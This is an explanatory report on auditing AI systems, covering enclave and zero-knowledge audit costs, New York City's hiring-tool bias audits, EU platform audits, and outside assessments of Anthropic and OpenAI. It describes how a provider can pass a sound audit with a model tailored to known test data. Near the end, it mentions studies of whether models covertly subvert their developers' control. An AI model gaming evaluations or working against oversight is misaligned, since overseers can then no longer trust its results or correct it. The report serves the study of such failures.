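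The cost table needs careful reading. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype costs $5.80 in an enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics processor. They conclude that it costs 21.7 times as much, but that figure is based on the $2.61 price for ordinary processors outside any enclave. Most of the 48-fold difference comes from ordinary processors being slow at running language models, not from security. With the same four cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine, some of whose cores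 the test couldn't use.

### What newer hardware has changed

The prototype's enclaves could not use a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that one with built-in protection would reduce the overhead to about fivefold, and later measurements show far less. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 processor lowered throughput by 4 to 8 per cent. The loss shrank with more simultaneous requests and longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode.

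Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for multiple graphics processors as a limit. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters in protected mode and lost about 1.5 per cent of throughput on four processors and about 3 per cent on eight. Some standard software set-ups lost 30 to 40 per cent, which they traced to avoidable settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential computing business, and they measured how much the protection slows the model without testing whether it is secure. Even so, the slowdown is no longer a good reason to refuse an audit in an enclave.

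For models that still don't fit, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose spot checks in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and sends the customer fingerprints of the intermediate results. The customer later picks some sections of the calculation at random, and an enclave recalculates only those. Because the provider doesn't know the selection in advance, it risks being caught if it cheats, and the risk grows with repeated checks.

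The Gemini pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026 shows how much trust can remain in practice. According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud, using reserve prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The report describes the set-up but gives no scores.

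In the full design, each side reviews the code the other wants to run. Either side may black out secret passages if software confirms that they call only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Google's model depended on too much proprietary code for this, so AVERI accepted the set-up even though it could not have all the code inspected. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's statement, and outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so the testers relied on Google's good faith more than the report's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to work on them. They add that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review,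 not computing power.

The pilot also did not cover the model Google serves to users. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none offers NVIDIA's protected mode through the interface its customers use. Those customers can't get the signed answers that the last step of Attestable Audits requires.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, software that guides an audit through set-up, key exchange, proof and verification and works with different proof systems. The smallest test used a logistic regression with 110 parameters. The model made one prediction in 4.7 microseconds, but proving that prediction took roughly 100,000 times as long, at 409 or 607 milliseconds depending on the proof system. The proofs were 20 to 33 kilobytes,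 and the auditor's checks took a third of a second or less.

Image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took just under 8 seconds, because the software padded them to the same circuit size. Llama-3.1-8B has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 38-token summary, the median length in the Attestable Audits prototype, would take nine and a half hours.

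A provider can save time by proving only a random sample of its predictions. Proving one prediction in 100 cut the average time for the logistic regression to 5.7 milliseconds, but it gives an auditor full evidence only for the sampled predictions.

The proof also covers a rounded version of the model, because circuits can't handle ordinary decimal arithmetic. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error at up to 0.1 per cent, which could move a CV from just above the cut-off to just below it. The proof covers only the committed model, so the provider could run a different one in production. They call this the "deployment integrity gap" and recommend closing it with an enclave or a signed record of what the provider loads and serves.

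Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, applied such proofs to fair lending. They trained a logistic regression with four inputs, such as income and loan amount, on US mortgage applications from 2022. They then proved the size of the gap in approval rates between white and non-white applicants on 32,768 applications, split into 32 batches. Each batch took about 4 seconds to prove, or about two minutes in all, and checking all 32 proofs took under 2 seconds. The proved gap was 6.2 percentage points, close to the 6.5 points in the full set of 102,477 test applications. Proofs of a second measure, how well the model's predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, took about 15 seconds per batch.

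The first circuit added up all the rows at once, and at 8,192 rows its totals were off by 98 per cent because the numbers exceeded the circuit's range. A proof covers whatever the circuit computes, even if the result is wrong, so somebody has to check the circuit against an ordinary calculation first. Later, one batch kept failing because a single application had an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code. Limiting extreme values fixed this but also changed the true gap from 9.1 to 6.5 points, so a valid proof over the uncleaned data would have certified a misleading figure.

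The prototype does not implement the whole design. It has no separate commitment to the model's weights, and its software rejected the tree-based models that lenders commonly use. A zero-knowledge audit is already practical for a small, simple model, but of the two methods, only an enclave is realistic for a large language model.

### Whom the public has to trust

| Evidence | What the public has to trust |
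|---|---|
| Auditor's signed report | The auditor's honesty and competence, and that the provider supplied the right model |
| Enclave signature | The chip maker, its keys and closed firmware, and whoever checked the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the circuit and, for some systems, a one-off set-up ceremony |

Enclaves have a record of security failures. Uddin and colleagues point to Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks on an earlier generation of Intel's enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that the public can believe the score if it trusts any one of the chips. But a flaw in any one of them could leak the model or the test.

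Zero-knowledge proofs avoid dependence on a chip maker, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both of the proof systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested. They accept this risk for an audit that matters for five to ten years and recommend other, larger proofs for long-term archives. Uddin and colleagues regard the choice between enclaves and proofs as a policy decision, since enclaves are faster and simpler to deploy while proofs need no trusted hardware.

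Neither technology helps if the audit uses the wrong test or too lenient a pass mark. Uddin and colleagues warn that a loose threshold would give false assurance backed by a cryptographic proof.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a provider can pass a cryptographically sound audit with a model that fails in use. A provider that knew the audit data before fixing its model could obtain a certificate for over 99 per cent accuracy on those data, even though the model scored under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. Fairness audits had the same weakness, as models with almost no gap between men and women on the audit data had a gap close to the maximum of 1 on fresh data. The main experiments used decision trees, and preliminary tests suggest that other kinds of model are also affected.

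The proofs were valid, and the deployed model could be the same one that was certified. The mistake was treating a result on familiar data as evidence about new cases.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these offer no protection, and the other three become vulnerable when the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their designers had envisaged. The three resistant schemes still give a formal guarantee only for the data they check. The Attestable Audits prototype ran on public benchmarks, so its signatures would be just as valid for a model tailored to those benchmarks.

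### Commit first, then draw the test

The repair is mainly a matter of order:

1. The provider commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, independently of the model and its training data, from the population the model will serve.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the criterion on those cases.

The provider can no longer fit the model to the test, because the commitment prevents any change once the cases are known. Luck and colleagues prove that a pass then also says something about new cases. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, *δ* a safety margin and *n* the number of fresh cases. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most *t* + *δ*. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is *t* or lower is at most:

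2e^(−2*nδ*²)

The chance of passing a model whose true rate is above *t* + 2*δ* has the same limit. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the limit is about 0.07 per cent. If the acceptable error rate is 5 per cent, the pass mark is 7 per cent, and a certificate supports the claim that the true rate is at most 9 per cent. With 40,000 cases, the margin can shrink to 1 point, which lowers the pass mark to 6 per cent and the certified maximum to 7 per cent.

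The bank would need five years to collect 10,000 applications, but the formula gives a larger sample than this example needs because it has to work for any error rate. By an exact calculation for 5, 7 and 9 per cent, about 2,000 cases are enough to keep both risks near or below 0.1 per cent. The auditor also needs to know the correct answer for every case, which is harder for hiring than for reading a scanned page.

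Once the provider has seen the test cases, auditing a second attempt or a new version of the model requires drawing new ones, which makes every audit more expensive. An enclave can reduce this cost by hiding the cases from the provider, so that they stay usable for longer. But every published score reveals a little about them, and the formal guarantee applies only to fresh data.

The provider must not control the pool the auditor samples from, either. Uddin and colleagues note that a bank could remove awkward cases from its records before the draw. They propose that the bank commit to its full records when it files its regular reports, and that a public source of random numbers then select the rows. The supervisor would have to announce the date of the draw in advance. Otherwise, a supervisor who wanted to help a bank could wait for a number that selected favorable rows. Their experiment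 used a fixed number and left out the commitment to the records, so this part of the proposal remains untested.

The repair works for accuracy and for gaps between groups, but it doesn't extend easily to privacy. To certify that a model was trained without exposing anyone's personal data, an auditor has to examine the training data, which the provider chooses. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal key, so that the provider could not invent or duplicate people, but they leave designing an efficient and secure scheme to later research.

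## Published hiring-tool audits under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools to publish a table showing how each tool treats different groups. Because the tables are public, researchers can study what companies produce when a law requires them to commission an audit. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

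### What employers must do

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that the department added in 2023, an employer may use a covered tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only on these conditions:

- An independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
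- The employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

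These duties fall on the employer rather than the tool's provider, but a provider may commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the provider. The city does not approve or license auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

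### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

If the tool selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0 per cent), so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. The auditor repeats this for seven race and ethnicity categories and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex.

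If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median of all applicants. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, so the published ratio can differ from the ratio of the employer's selection rates. Suppose 510 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women score above the CV tool's median. The published table would show a ratio of 0.96. If a bank interviews only people who score 90 or more, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women do, the ratio of interview rates is 0.50, but the table would not include it.

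The rules also don't make clear which stage of hiring the audit should measure. In the bank's earlier figures, the ratio was 0.93 for the shortlist and 0.65 for interviews, and an auditor could defend using either. The rules define the selection rate as the share of a group that moves forward in hiring or receives a certain classification from the tool, and the city's example counts applicants chosen for an interview "after use of" a tool.

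Most readers will compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. Neither a ratio of 0.75 nor one of 0.85 establishes whether the procedure illegally discriminates.

Local Law 144 does not include the four-fifths rule or any other passing score. The department states in its answers that the law requires no action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

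Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Because the limit is a percentage, it does little to keep out unreliable figures. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants, including two groups of four people each. Both groups are above the limit, even though one person shifts a group's rate by 25 percentage points. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900. The summary must still give the excluded group's size and rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

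### Which tools the law covers

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The 2023 rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

A bank in New York that shortlists everyone who scores 70 or more on the CV tool is covered by the law, because the score alone decides. A second bank using the same tool is not covered if it shows recruiters every CV and tells them to give the score no more weight than experience or references. Each bank decides for itself whether it is covered, and nobody reviews that decision before the bank starts using the tool. An outsider can't tell from the second bank's website whether its recruiters follow their instructions or just go by the score.

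### The search for audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students looked through the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, searching for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

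| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice. The count of notices may be too low, because employers can send them by email or post and the students did not apply for jobs. The audits were hard to find even for trained searchers, who often gave up after clicking through well over a dozen pages. Some employers had put them in a website footer, and others had put them in a general careers FAQ. Most of the documents that students identified as audit reports were something else, such as diversity statements.

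The sample leans towards employers of graduates, and the students searched only a few months after enforcement began. But a longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

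### Why so few employers publish one

Low use of automated hiring tools is unlikely to be the main reason. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that found more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications. Such software often includes automated screening, but a company can use it just to store CVs, so the figure does not show how many use a tool that the law covers.

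Other employers may use the tools but fall outside the law, or arrange their hiring to avoid being covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. These replies came from a small minority of the sample, and an employer breaking the law would have had little reason to admit it. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

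Some evidence also points to plain non-compliance. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

An employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason to keep it private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the published audit could serve as evidence in it. The law does not protect employers from such lawsuits if they publish.

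Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, including that the employer has never heard of the law or is still looking for an auditor. Most plausibly, many employers decide, rightly or wrongly, that they are not covered, and some withhold bad results. Nobody can estimate from websites how common each reason is. To find out, the city would have to pick employers at random and examine how their recruiters use the scores.

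This uncertainty also affects the published audits. Wright and colleagues found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.80. (They put the share above 0.80 at 96 per cent, but their own count gives nearly 98.) If employers tend to publish only good results, these ratios make the city's hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### What 116 audits contained

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected cover 116 audits, each a set of results for one tool and one type of job. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. The earlier study found nine in 386, or 2.3 per cent, but much of the difference arises because it counted individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit has up to 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.80, independently of the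 rest, about 38 per cent of audits would have at least one low ratio.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. Some of the groups compared are so small that a low ratio means little. In the city's own example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

**Missing data.** In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked it for most of them. Employers cannot fill these gaps by guessing from names, because the department does not allow inferred data. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *a* applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unidentified applicants, the group's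 true selection rate lies between:

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 per cent of the group with the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.90. If there were 30 more applicants whose race is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15, assuming the other group's rate stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation where they could and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That is an extreme case, because the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28 per cent.

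The uncertainty can be reduced with information the employer already has, because it knows how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, even if it doesn't know their race. If the tool selected 12 of the 30 in the example, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 1.02. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate for unidentified applicants, which the law does not require.

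Auditors must normally use records of real applicants. They may use test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, but the department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for test data. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some cases, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people.

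Several employers can share one audit that combines their records. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on the shared audit only if it has contributed data, but the rules set no minimum contribution. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers that contained identical results, apparently from the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

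Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use for 86 per cent of the audits, although employers must publish it, or the type of job for 62 per cent. More than half of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it compares each group with the most selected one. Auditors had often used a different group for comparison, for instance because they had left out small groups when choosing it.

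The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without a version number for the tool, a reader can't tell whether a change in the ratios came from the software or from the applicants.

Some companies nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format and published rules for reaching a verdict. The archive would be the easiest to introduce, and it would stop employers from replacing an old report unnoticed.

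### How pooling can hide a gap

Combining records reduces sampling error by giving the auditor larger groups, but it can also hide or reverse a difference between groups. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants from groups X and Y for two jobs.

| | X selected | Y selected | Less selected group and its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | Y, 0.75 |
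| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | Y, 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 400 (30%) | 149 of 400 (37.25%) | X, 0.805 |

Y is selected less often than X for both jobs, with ratios below 0.80. In the pooled figures, X is selected less often, and its ratio is just above the four-fifths line. The order reverses because most Y applicants applied for job A, where the tool selects almost half of all applicants, while most X applicants applied for job B, where it selects fewer than one in five. An audit that published only the last row would hide Y's low ratios and wrongly identify X as the disadvantaged group.

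*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling applications hid gaps between racial groups in the records of pymetrics, whose software assesses applicants through online games. The study covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. In the pooled data, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio for every other racial group was also above 0.80, in line with pymetrics' own earlier analysis.

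They then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. In the invented example, job A would meet both conditions, but the gap in job B could easily be due to chance. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they also applied a statistical correction. Without the correction, 17.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. With it, 10.6 per cent did, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

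This is stronger evidence than the published audits offer, because the researchers had the individual records and pymetrics could not veto their findings. But only 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race, the data predate the enforcement of Local Law 144, and software that reads CVs may behave differently from games. Adverse impact is also not in itself illegal, and the study doesn't show whom the employers eventually hired.

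The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule call for assessing discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to do the same. But the department says in its answers that employers can share an audit even if they used the tool to hire for different types of position, and the city's main example appears to merge all their records into one table. Results for single jobs will often rest on small numbers, so auditors should publish them alongside the pooled figure, with the size of each group.

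### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work on Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

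No tribunal has confirmed these possible violations, and one company may account for several. The gap is still large for two reviews of the same documents. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison also covers only companies that had published something, so it does not show how many others should have.

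The department had relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75 per cent never reached the department. Few applicants can complain, since an employer that ignores the law won't have told them about the tool. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, they include better routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also expect enforcement to become stricter. Their employer, DCI Consulting, audits hiring tools and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

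These promises concern enforcement, not the content of the audits. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires selection rates and impact ratios by category, as it did in 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, still refers to the start of enforcement in July 2023 as a future event.

The department has become more active under its current commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the department has more money and staff and that companies should expect more aggressive enforcement. The alert describes the department's work as a whole, so it doesn't show that the department now checks hiring audits more carefully.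 The interviews and demonstrations would be the most useful of the promised changes, because they would let the department see how much weight recruiters give the score and therefore whether employers that claim to be exempt really are.

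## Audits of large online platforms and frontier AI developers

An auditor needs little more than a count of applicants by group to audit a hiring tool under New York's law. EU law gives auditors of the largest online platforms far more access, requiring the platforms to open their data and premises to an auditor every year. Since August 2026, outside assessors have also examined internal records at Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. OpenAI followed in November on narrower terms.

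### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of these duties concern AI, especially the recommender systems that decide which posts or videos each user sees. A platform must explain the main criteria its recommender uses, assess its service's risks every year, and take measures to reduce them. Under Article 37, each company must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year.

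The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company has to provide all relevant data, answer questions and let the auditor onto its premises.

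Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, which sets the rules for these audits, requires a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning a high but not absolute one. The term comes from financial auditing and does not correspond to a percentage of confidence. Its practical meaning depends on the duty being audited. An auditor can be almost certain whether a platform has published a contact address. But the DSA also requires a platform's measures against risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the law leaves open the criteria for judging this.

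For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breaks one duty out of eighty gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks forty. A count of overall opinions is therefore a poor guide to how well platforms comply. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on a duty, the report must explain why. Because a missing conclusion is not a pass, readers should count these duties separately.

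The audit opinion does not bind the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against these companies, and even a positive opinion creates no presumption of compliance. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found that the platform's blue check mark deceived users. Anyone could pay for the mark, and X did not meaningfully verify who was behind the account. The DSA's ban on deceptive design has no measurable threshold. An auditor could confirm that the check mark worked as X's documentation described without determining whether users would misunderstand it, which was the question the Commission decided.

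The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with its response to the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must then send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the removals.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No law of this kind governs assessments of frontier developers, so the company and the assessor agree on the terms themselves. The most extensive assessment so far looked at a company rather than a product, examining how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, a company could advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

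The assessor was METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. On 15 October, during this work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

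*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for access. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Access therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale. At Anthropic, METR learned more about the company's research than testing the models could have shown, but it had to rely on the company for benchmark scores.

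METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate was based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

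| Analysis of the index | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other defensible choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out the choice of which models to include, and that METR found most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

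METR judged that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI, but did not measure this share. Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computing time, and the experiments may lead nowhere.

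Much of this caution did not reach the public. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That summary omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks and the fact that a defensible analysis of the same index gives 1.1.

### What the August risk report left out

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with access to both the public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company added that a factor above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied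 1.97.

The public sentence was therefore literally compatible with the private estimate, but it understated the acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

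The review is good evidence that access to internal documents is valuable, because testing the released models could not have exposed a difference in wording between two versions of a report. It also shows that an assessor without enforcement power can publicly disagree with the company that gave it access.

The finding is also limited because METR compared Anthropic's public statements with its internal records, relying on the company's own material throughout. Most of that material would score 1 on the 0-to-3 scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed for audit evidence, because the company controls it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered its records, but the assessment wasn't designed to detect alterations.

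### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each agreement has its own subject and terms. The table adds METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

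| Assessor | Subject | Who sets the scope | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could refuse requests | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed beforehand | Confidential information; some of what employees say |
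| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The two agree on the run and the access; METR sets priorities within them | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreed beforehand; OpenAI decides on any further access | Non-public information; all results on models used only internally |
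| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training by analysing the inside of the model | Agreed beforehand, mainly to serve OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

The assessors write and publish their own reports, although OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. The terms restrict the assessors in ways that limit what readers can learn.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. They may read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and a large number of records from earlier runs. At least one model is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about it. The public report will therefore cover only released models, even if the most worrying finding concerns one that OpenAI's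 staff already use. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's and plans a more complete assessment for early 2027.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

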